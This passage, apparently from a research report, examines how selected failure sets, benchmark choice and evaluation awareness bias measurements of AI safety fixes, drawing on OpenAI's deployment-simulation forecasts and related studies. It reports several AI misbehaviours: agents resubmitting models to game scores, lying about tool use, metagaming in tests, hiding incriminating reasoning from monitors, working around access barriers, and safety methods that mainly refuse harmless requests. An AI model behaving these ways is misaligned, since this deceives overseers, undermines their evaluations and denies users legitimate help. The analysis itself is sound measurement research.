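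A single benchmark also gave higher scores to models that refused more. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check for needless refusals closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for methods that passed. One method left a model that answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, a problem that HarmBench's harmful prompts could not reveal.

This is the best available evidence that a varied failure set limits the bias. Variety seems to make the measurement less biased and to steer developers towards a fix that works more widely. However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The prompt-injection result comes from one team, and the main runs had more test items as well as more sources. A stricter experiment would give every team the same number of items and vary only the number of sources.

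Developers cannot assume that a fix will transfer between two jailbreak tests just because models that resist one tend to resist the other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety benchmarks and found a very clear correlation among three jailbreak tests, although many of the other benchmarks were barely correlated. Chen and colleagues, whose jailbreak fixes failed to transfer, used different tests, but the two findings are compatible. Models with very different training may vary in their general resistance to jailbreaks, which affects their scores on every test. A fix that agents chose for its score on one test need not change that general resistance.

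### When tests disagree about the better fix

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher tuning score predicted a better Petri result. For two failures, they took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking and ran 100 audits on each. The table shows the average Petri scores, where lower is safer.

| Method's position in the tuning ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
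| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception had improved the model at least slightly on every tuning benchmark, since otherwise its geometric mean would have been zero. The same method made the model significantly worse under Petri. A method can therefore produce small gains on several benchmarks and still make the model worse on another test.

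The Petri scores hardly changed between the middle and the top of the ranking. Luck among the top scorers could explain this, or a limit on what half an hour of training can achieve. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The ranking of two methods can also reverse when the test changes. In another pair of runs, a judge model rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. For power seeking, the winning method from this search matched the ordinary search's winner on the tuning benchmarks and was much safer under Petri. For sycophancy, the new search's winner did better than the ordinary search's winner on the benchmarks but worse under Petri, where it was only just safer than the untrained model. A developer who saw only the benchmarks would have chosen the sycophancy method that performed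 worse in open-ended conversations. With one run for each failure, the experiment cannot show whether novelty itself helps or hurts.

### Selection inside the trial

The trial is itself subject to selection bias. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from human researchers on all seven failures that the humans worked on. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the highest biases the agents' score upwards, and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

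Some of the agents exploited this bias deliberately. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers excluded it. Human developers who rerun a test until the result looks good are relying on luck in the same way, usually without a monitor to flag it.

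Chen and colleagues picked small models with plenty of room to improve, and for each failure they preferred the model with the most room. That is reasonable for developing a fix, but the gains may be smaller for a model that seldom fails. Regression to the mean could also exaggerate the gains slightly, because a typical benchmark has about 200 items, which leaves a baseline score near 50 per cent uncertain by about 7 points in either direction.

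The checks on general ability were loose. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not moderate damage. Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as proxies for behaviour in deployment, and did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

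### One fix and ten kinds of failure

In a larger trial, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. They scored every version in 548 adversarial conversations run by Petri. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each of two resulting models closed on seven of the ten harms.

| Kind of harm | Best version that passed every check | Highest-scoring version, which failed the refusal check |
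|---|---|---|
| Help with causing harm | 9.4 | 43.2 |
| Misinformation | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| Self-harm | 13.3 | 57.8 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7 | 64.5 |
| Deception | 22.9 | 48.6 |
| Child safety | 37.8 | 30.9 |
| Sexual content | 53.7 | 76.7 |

The version that passed worked much better on some types of failure than on others. It closed 42.5 per cent of the gap on concealing uncertainty, for example. Its measured effect would be about 11 per cent on a test split equally between misinformation and help with causing harm, but about 48 per cent on a test split equally between sexual content and concealing uncertainty, even with the same model, auditor and judge. These percentages come from severity scores, so they are not exactly shares of failures removed, but the mix of failures affects them in the same way.

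The rejected version looks better on nine of the ten harms, but it failed because it refused harmless requests more often. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed on needless refusals. Without that check, the researchers would have picked a model that got much of its safety from being less helpful.

This trial used Petri for the training score, so Petri could not also be an independent test. The same is true of an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, raising the early version's Petri score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent.

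### How different a held-out test should be

A held-out test that closely resembles the original failures may not reveal a fix's weaknesses. *DRAFT* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a new method, also called DRAFT, for training judges that decide whether an agent's actions were safe. After training on the ASSEBench dataset, both kinds of judge did well on R-Judge, which contains very similar records and risks. On AuraGen, a less similar dataset, the ordinary judge did much worse, while the DRAFT judge held up better. When the researchers trained on AuraGen and tested on ASSEBench, the ordinary judge's predictions were nearly useless. R-Judge alone would have given little reason to prefer either method. The pharmacy's 30 secret prompts would have the same weakness if both testers had searched in the same way.

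A held-out test can also measure something other than the behaviour developers want to change. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a model on failures from two agent-safety tests, then evaluated it on a third test that had supplied none of them. The model became better at telling safe records of other agents' conduct from unsafe ones. This is useful evidence of transfer, but it does not show that the model became better at avoiding unsafe conduct itself.

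Switching tests may also do little about evaluation awareness, because a model might recognise all of them as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in 2026 about work by Britain's AI Security Institute, counts how often models mention a test without prompting and separately measures how well they can tell tests from real use when asked. Some awareness may be unavoidable, since a model could reasonably doubt that anyone would already trust it with a high-stakes task.

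If safety training makes a model more alert to signs of a test, the training's measured effect might hold up on the tuning benchmarks, the held-out test and Petri, but shrink with real users. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness. This rule does not address a model that already recognised the scenarios before training. A more direct check would change the clues that a scenario is a test while keeping the temptation to misbehave the same, to see whether the fix works only when the clues are present.

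### Which failures each fix repairs

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, measured the effects of several fixes on different kinds of task failure. They used 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks and ran four models on them in nearly 900,000 trials. They varied three other things:

- the *skill*, a piece of written guidance added to the model's instructions;
- the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools and handles its answers;
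- the *budget* of text, time and steps that the model could use.

Each comparison changed one of these, or the model itself, on the same tasks.

The researchers labelled the first decisive error in a failed run before they looked at which fixes had worked. The order matters because someone who knows that a run succeeded with a better harness may be tempted to call the original problem a harness failure. The table shows the percentage of one small model's failed runs that succeeded after each change. The richer harness reports errors to the model and allows up to three retries.

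| Kind of failure | Plain rerun | Added skill | Richer harness | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution or answer format (428 failures) | 4.3 | 18.4 | 33.5 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Procedure (53 failures) | 9.4 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Missing knowledge or no answer (267 failures) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 65.5 |

For execution failures, the richer harness beat the average of the other three fixes by 9.58 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.77 to 13.93). Switching to a stronger model rescued more failures of every kind, but Jin and colleagues point out that this replaces the agent rather than repairing it.

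The plain reruns serve as an untreated control. For procedural failures, the richer harness and the rerun had the same success rate, 9.4 per cent. A developer who tested only the harness might have credited it with repairing nearly a tenth of these failures, even though rerunning the agent worked equally often.

The table also contains a real version of the pharmacy's choice between fixes X and Y. The harness does better than the skill on execution failures but worse on procedural ones. In a failure set with only these two kinds, the harness does better overall if execution failures make up more than about 43 per cent of the set, and the skill does better below that share. The exact figure is uncertain because the 53 procedural failures all come from one benchmark.

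Finding the cause of a failure can select for failures that are easier to fix. Jin and colleagues could label only 56.5 per cent of the failures across the four models. The richer harness fixed 16.8 per cent of the labelled failures but only 5.4 per cent of the others, which works out at about 12 per cent overall. Developers who test a fix only on the failures they understand may therefore overestimate how well it works, even if they have understood those failures correctly.

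An author who checked 200 of the labels agreed on the exact cause in 78 per cent of cases. When the researchers allowed for labelling errors, the harness still had an advantage on execution failures.

### Failures with and without an error signal

Some failed runs contain a visible sign of trouble, such as a crashed program or an answer in a forbidden format, while others end with a wrong answer and no such sign. Jin and colleagues used only the original runs to sort the small model's failures into these two groups, then checked how many succeeded with the richer harness.

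On SQuAD, a reading test, the harness rescued 76.9 per cent of the 798 failures that had an error signal and 1.3 per cent of the 597 that did not, or about 45 per cent overall. With the same fix, model and benchmark, a tester who collected failures from error logs would have measured an effect of 77 per cent, while one who sampled all the failures would have measured 45. A tester who collected only the wrong answers that raised no error would have found almost no effect.

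The gap was also large on two tests that require combining facts from several articles, at 63.5 against 1.8 per cent on one and 24.2 against 1.5 per cent on the other. It was small for spreadsheet work, at 21.5 against 17.4 per cent. On a test of following written procedures, the researchers found no clear difference. An error signal is therefore not always enough for a model to repair its mistake. In a set of programming tasks, test results showed that the model's code had failed, but the model rarely corrected it because the results did not indicate a solution.

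Nearly all the rescues on SQuAD corrected the format of an answer, which has little to do with safety. But many unsafe answers resemble the failures without a signal. For example, when the pharmacy's assistant recommends twelve tablets in a well-formed sentence, its software reports no error.

Jin and colleagues describe a task failure of this sort, in which an agent made a payment without meeting a required condition. The payment went through without an error, so error feedback could not help. A skill that told the agent to check the condition first raised its success rate on that benchmark by 13 to 15 points, and the richer harness did not reduce the gain.

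### The same fix in a different system

The rest of the system determines which failures remain for a fix to repair. One skill was an 18-word instruction for the small model to use only the supplied text and return the shortest passage that answered the question. With the simplest harness, it raised the SQuAD score by 66.2 points. The gain fell to 18.4 points with a harness that set out a standard format for answers, and to 2.2 points when the harness also reported errors.

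The model could already answer most of the questions. When asked which company had won a free advertisement during the Super Bowl, it gave the right answer in a full sentence but failed because the scorer accepted only an exact match. When the researchers instead checked whether each reply contained the right answer, the model scored 96.1 per cent without the skill. The skill had mostly raised the score by getting correct answers accepted, and the richer harness did the same.

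Jin and colleagues classified 96 combinations of skill, model and benchmark. In 18, a gain of at least 5 points shrank substantially when they switched from the simplest harness to the one with error feedback. In 12, the gain stayed about the same. All 18 cases of shrinkage came from three benchmarks with strict answer formats, so the effect may be less common elsewhere. Even so, the finding is a good reason to remeasure old fixes after a major change. If the pharmacy adds a filter that blocks any tablet count above the label, the paragraph in the system prompt may prevent few overdoses beyond those the filter already blocks.

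A fix can also exploit a peculiarity of the test. In a set of 124 multiple-choice mathematics questions, 53 included a recurring option that was correct whenever it appeared. One skill learned to favour it. The small model's accuracy rose from 11.2 to 71.5 per cent on those 53 questions but fell from 52.7 to 43.7 per cent on the other 71. Accuracy across the whole set rose substantially, which hid the loss on questions without the recurring option.

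For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the skill helped on the first group of questions and hurt on the second. The two effects almost exactly cancelled, so the average effect was zero. The researchers defined these groups after seeing the results, so the sizes of the effects need confirmation on new questions.

### Fixes that spoil successes

A fix may repair some failures and turn some successes into failures. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this with a *critic*, a small model that monitors an agent and predicts whether the agent will fail. When the predicted risk passed 60 per cent, the system either undid the agent's latest action or added a warning for the agent to read.

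Three rates determine whether this helps:

- p is the share of tasks that fail without the fix.
- r, the *recovery rate*, is the share of those failures that succeed with the fix.
- d, the *disruption rate*, is the share of the original successes that fail with the fix.

The fix gains p × r of all tasks and loses (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, and therefore

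p > d/(r + d)

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or about 82 per cent. The agent failed about 89 per cent of the tasks without help, so the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points. In a larger test with 202 tasks, the best version of the fix raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

The next table keeps r and d the same and changes only the share of failures in the test set.

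| Share of tasks that fail without the fix | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | +12 points |
| 89% | +4.5 points |
| 82% | about 0 |
| 50% | −22 points |
| 10% | −49 points |

The pharmacy's 100 prompts correspond to the top row, where no fix can get a negative score. Even a test with a few successes can give a fix a score with the wrong sign if failures are much more common in the test than in real use.

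With ordinary customers, the pharmacy's assistant recommended overdoses in about 1 per cent of conversations. Suppose the new paragraph really prevents 74 per cent of these recommendations. It would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about 0.75 per cent of the other conversations, or 1 in 134, assuming a spoiled conversation is as bad as an overdose recommendation. If a spoiled conversation were only a tenth as bad, perhaps because the assistant sent someone to a pharmacist unnecessarily, the limit would rise to about 7.5 per cent.

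Vasudev and colleagues saw large drops in scores on tasks where agents usually succeeded. On HotPotQA, a question-answering test, a model called MiniMax-M2.1 scored 64 per cent without the critic and at most 38.5 per cent with it. Two other models lost little or nothing in their best settings. The critic predicted failures well. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, it ranked the failing run as riskier about 94 per cent of the time.

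More accurate predictions would not have helped much. The researchers calculated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success rates by just 4 to 8 points. The larger problem was how the agents reacted to being interrupted. All the disruptions they traced began in the first two steps, often after the agent had already found the right answer. In one case, an agent knew which star of the television series *Roseanne* appeared in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted it, and the agent started searching. The critic then interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

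The formula is an arithmetic identity, so it always gives the right sign for the tasks on which r, d and p were measured. It becomes a prediction when developers apply the rates from a pilot to real use, and that prediction can be wrong. Vasudev and colleagues argue that r and d depend mainly on the agent, but the measured d differed between task sets for the same model, Qwen-3-8B. The fix spoiled 11 of 58 successes (19 per cent) in one HotPotQA run, compared with 56 per cent in the household pilot. The pilot figure is rough, since the agent succeeded at only about five of the 50 tasks in a typical run. Still, a test set with a different mix of tasks may change r and d as well as p.

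Jin and colleagues' data show the same trade-off with a different fix. On the mathematics benchmark, a richer harness with error feedback and retries fixed 410 of 3,460 failures but turned 442 of 2,492 successes into failures. Tested on the failures alone, the harness would have seemed to fix about 12 per cent of them, but it slightly lowered the success rate across all the questions. Some answers would have changed in either direction on a plain rerun, so the harness did not cause all of these changes.

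Neither trial measured harmful behaviour, but the position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) challenges the assumption that extra safety training is harmless at worst. It cites an earlier result about account deletion, in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the model it came from.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a fix like theirs. For the pharmacy, 50 ordinary conversations would probably contain no overdose recommendation, so it could not use them to estimate r. The pharmacy would do better to estimate r on prompts known to cause failures, with a control rerun, and d on a random sample of ordinary conversations. If it checked 400 conversations that the old assistant handled well and the new paragraph spoiled none of them, it could be about 95 per cent confident that d was below 0.75 per cent.

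## Evidence from deployed systems

The pharmacy's chat logs contain the questions its customers ask, so it could have the repaired assistant answer last month's messages and count the overdose recommendations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has done this on a large scale with new models. It also compared the results with those from prompts it had chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Of the published studies, this one appears to come closest to comparing a selected failure set with a representative sample from the same source.

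### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the current model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
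4. Fix the judge's instructions, then use the judge (another language model) to count each kind of failure. The share of failing replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The sample does not depend on whether the old model failed, so it includes cases that the old model handled well and the new one might not. This also prevents regression to the mean from making the new model look better than it is. Developers can run the old model on the same messages as an untreated control, which OpenAI has since begun to do. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, OpenAI compared two simulations to remove some of the errors that affect both. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in roughly 0.07 per cent of replies, about 40 per cent more often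 than GPT-5.5.

The main study covered four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The judge looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI forbids, such as help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

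### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If 10 replies in 100,000 actually fail, that error would give a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. The table gives examples for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Simulation forecast | Previous model's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
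|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a sharp fall in the rate of this behavior, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate.

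One can also forecast without a simulation by assuming that the previous model's rates will continue. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and its average score was slightly worse. The data did not support the researchers' registered hypothesis that the simulation would do better (p = 0.66).

OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 kinds of failure whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate than the rival forecast for eight of them. But the rival forecast is always "no change", so counting only large changes selects the cases where that forecast was wrong. The simulation was more accurate for only three of the nine kinds that changed less, though selecting small changes favours the rival forecast. Developers also do not know before release which rates will change.

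Still, a forecast that repeats last month's rate can never predict a change, while the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. Simulation can also reveal unfamiliar failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about when they tested the search.

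### Selected failures compared with a random sample

OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts* also come from real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on it do not represent ordinary traffic. It has still used the set in launch decisions, as developers would use any other failure set.

The set covers nine of the kinds of forbidden content. Across three changes of model, that makes 27 cases in which to predict whether a real failure rate would rise or fall. The simulation was right in 20 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the Challenging Prompts 7 times.

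Those 13 cases are weaker evidence than the percentages (92 and 54) make them seem, because the two methods disagreed on only five of them. The simulation was right on all five, but three concerned extremism, where no model had failed any Challenging Prompt, so the prompt set could not predict anything. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the prompt set on 7.

To compare predicted rates as well as directions, the researchers used results from three earlier models to convert scores on the Challenging Prompts into estimates of real failure rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than these estimates did in six of nine categories, including all four whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its advantage was clear in the blind analysis (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates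 less accurate, which raised p to 0.047. They do not treat this corrected result as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

The size of each improvement matters more to someone testing a fix. The next table shows how much the failure rate fell from one model to the next, calculated from the study's published rates. It includes every case in which failures became rarer both on the Challenging Prompts and in real use.

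| New model and kind of failure | Reduction on Challenging Prompts | Reduction in simulation | Reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, hate | 87% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2, sexual content involving minors | 90% | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2, non-violent wrongdoing | 53% | 27% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, harassment | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, self-harm | 35% | 82% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, non-violent wrongdoing | 100% | 39% | 14% |
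| GPT-5.4, self-harm | 72% | 11% | 26% |

The Challenging Prompts overstated the improvement in all seven cases. The simulation was closer to the real figure in five of them, though it was badly wrong about self-harm for GPT-5.2. The real self-harm rates were about 5 per 100,000 replies, so they could have varied substantially by chance.

Some improvements on the Challenging Prompts did not occur in real use. GPT-5.2 produced less forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.1 on these prompts but 67 per cent more with real users, and the simulation did not show this increase either. For help with violent wrongdoing, results on the Challenging Prompts moved in the opposite direction from those in real use at all three releases.

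The statistical theory predicts this pattern for a selected failure set, but the study cannot show that selection alone caused it. OpenAI runs the Challenging Prompts without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT. Some of the prompts may also not be failures. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's apparent decline on hate speech to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

### When the model recognises a test

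The researchers also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Another monitor checked the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, which means thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

| Source of the conversations | Recognised as a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
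|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The copy often recognised tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

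A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. On the mathematics questions, the copy recognised nearly every test, but the model seldom thought about grading while it worked. The rates also vary between tests of the same type. In the scheming tests, which come from an earlier trial of anti-scheming training, 26.8 per cent of samples contained an explicit statement that the model was in an alignment test. Most of these samples came from one large test, where the rate was 43.7 per cent. The other 14 tests each had a rate of about 14 per cent or less.

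Even so, Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Comparing failure rates before and after a fix does not remove the problem, because the fix may work better when the model is thinking about its grader. Suppose a fix removes 90 per cent of failures when the model is metagaming and 20 per cent when it is not, and that failures are equally common in both conditions. At the metagaming rate of the scheming tests, the measured effect would be 63 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in real use if the model did not metagame there.

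Replaying real conversations should give a result near 20, which may be the method's greatest advantage for testing fixes. But the monitor can count only the metagaming that a model writes down, so a model that stopped mentioning its suspicions would look less aware than it was.

### Why a new release is not a trial of one fix

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a safety fix. A new model differs from the old one in its training data, abilities and style as well as its safety training. After release, OpenAI also updates system prompts, and people bring different questions from week to week. In the study, failure rates typically varied more within one model's lifetime than between one model and the next. The pharmacy could easily mistake a seasonal fall in questions about cold remedies for the effect of its new paragraph.

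OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a new model's apparent benefit can depend on the test. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of agent tasks.

| Failure and test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted shortcut in very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | 70% |
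| Harmful outcomes in artificial office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding work by OpenAI staff | not given | not given | about 53% |

The replayed coding work is closest to real use and shows the smallest reduction. The tests measure different behaviour, so the differences between their results do not show how much any one test exaggerates the reduction. OpenAI designed the hacking test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and chose the hardest tasks. It cautions that Astra's result of zero on this test does not prove the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

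The 53 per cent reduction may be an overestimate. The judge identifies misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent reduction could therefore be misbehaviour that still occurs but that the judge no longer detects.

The office tasks also allow a cleaner comparison, because the researchers tested the same models with and without the policy on when to ask the user for approval. For Sol, adding the policy reduced harmful outcomes by 57 per cent overall. It removed 81 per cent of unauthorised transactions, but only 38 per cent of data leaks and 35 per cent of unauthorised messages to outsiders. For Astra, which had few harmful outcomes left to prevent, the reduction was only 12 per cent. The policy's measured effect therefore varied widely between types of failure. OpenAI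 designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the results cannot show how much the policy helps real users.

Developers could run such a trial on realistic material by replaying the same conversations with and without a single fix. This is harder with agents, because the files and websites they used have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. OpenAI's researchers used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judge was shown pairs of real and simulated records and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the judge chose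 the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private logs, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat could substitute for them. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, which volunteers shared in return for free access to older models. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

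Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that the substitute's errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools or longer tasks as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3 per cent of the sample consists of a single greeting, so a model has few opportunities to lie about a tool.

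They also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found any misbehaviour in the models' replies to WildChat messages, then compared the ranking with published results from Petri. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Ordinary chats are very different from Petri's staged high-stakes scenarios, so this is good evidence that a ranking of models can hold up when the discovery method changes, though we can learn little from it about the size of a fix's effect.

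Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safety that also shows up under pressure, or Petri's scores may depend largely on common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Changing the judge barely altered the rankings, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

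### Failures found through users' reactions

Developers can also search real conversations for failures without specifying them in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then to judge whether the assistant had done anything to cause it. Other models grouped the results into themes.

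Conversations that went badly were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained, so a test that ended with the assistant's reply could easily have missed it.

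The method also found some failures that users did not seem to notice. In one conversation, the assistant helped a user write increasingly intense pleas for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search flagged the conversation because the messages sounded distressed. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, and the same search could miss a scam written in a cheerful tone.

A search based on users' moods will tend to miss errors that please the user, harm to other people, and harm that appears after the conversation ends. It will also miss most violations if few conversations turn sour. For example, if 5 per cent of conversations turn sour and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they will make up fewer than 10 per cent of the conversations with violations.

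If developers test fixes on failures found this way, they may reward an assistant for keeping users happy while it goes on making mistakes. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses users' mood to guide the search and does not train models to improve it. That reduces the danger as long as developers keep the search separate from training.

OpenAI replays conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then counts both repetitions of that error and errors of any kind. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Counting only the flagged errors would have made the improvement look much larger.

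### What a sample of real use leaves out

Replaying conversations works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could occur nearly 500 times daily. In the GPT-5.4 study, the limit for discovering a new kind of failure was higher, about 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed the automated search would reliably notice only failures that appeared at least ten times.

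A forecast can match the outcome even when the judge is wrong, because the same judge counts failures before and after release. If it misses half the overdoses both times, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high as predicted.

Privacy limits which conversations the researchers can study and how well outsiders can check the results. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, where the failures may differ. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same data, so they depend on OpenAI's account of its own products. Registering forecasts in advance helps, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a hypothesis that failed. But it did not complete the next check, because by the time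 of GPT-5.6 it had changed its simulation too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened.

The simulation also uses past users to represent future ones. This mattered less than expected in the GPT-5.4 study, where the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. But these models were released within months of one another and did similar jobs. If the pharmacy let its assistant issue repeat prescriptions, last month's logs would contain no examples of customers using that feature. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how people adapt to the new model over a longer conversation.

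Adversarial testing remains necessary partly because attackers adapt the most. Old logs contain the tricks that worked on the old model, but red-teamers can invent new ones for the repaired version and try a new tool before any customer has used it. Random samples seldom contain rare disasters, so the researchers suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then reweighting the results to estimate the true rate. Red-teamers could help decide which conversations to oversample.

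## Failures with several causes: causal theory and accident investigations

The measured effect of a fix can also depend on what else was wrong when the failure happened. Suppose the pharmacy asks an AI agent to tidy its shared files. A manager types "remove the old stock lists" without saying which lists are old, and the agent has permission to delete any file. It deletes a list that the staff still use. The pharmacy could clarify the instruction, narrow the permission or do both. Whether each change appears to work depends on how the causes combine.

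### What "no single cause" can mean

A *but-for cause* is one without which the failure would not have happened. Many failures have several. Suppose a narrower permission would have confined the agent to an archive folder that did not contain the current list. The agent could then have misread the instruction without doing harm. A clear instruction would also have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's permissions. The deletion needed both the ambiguous instruction and the broad permission, so the two are *jointly necessary*, and each is a but-for cause.

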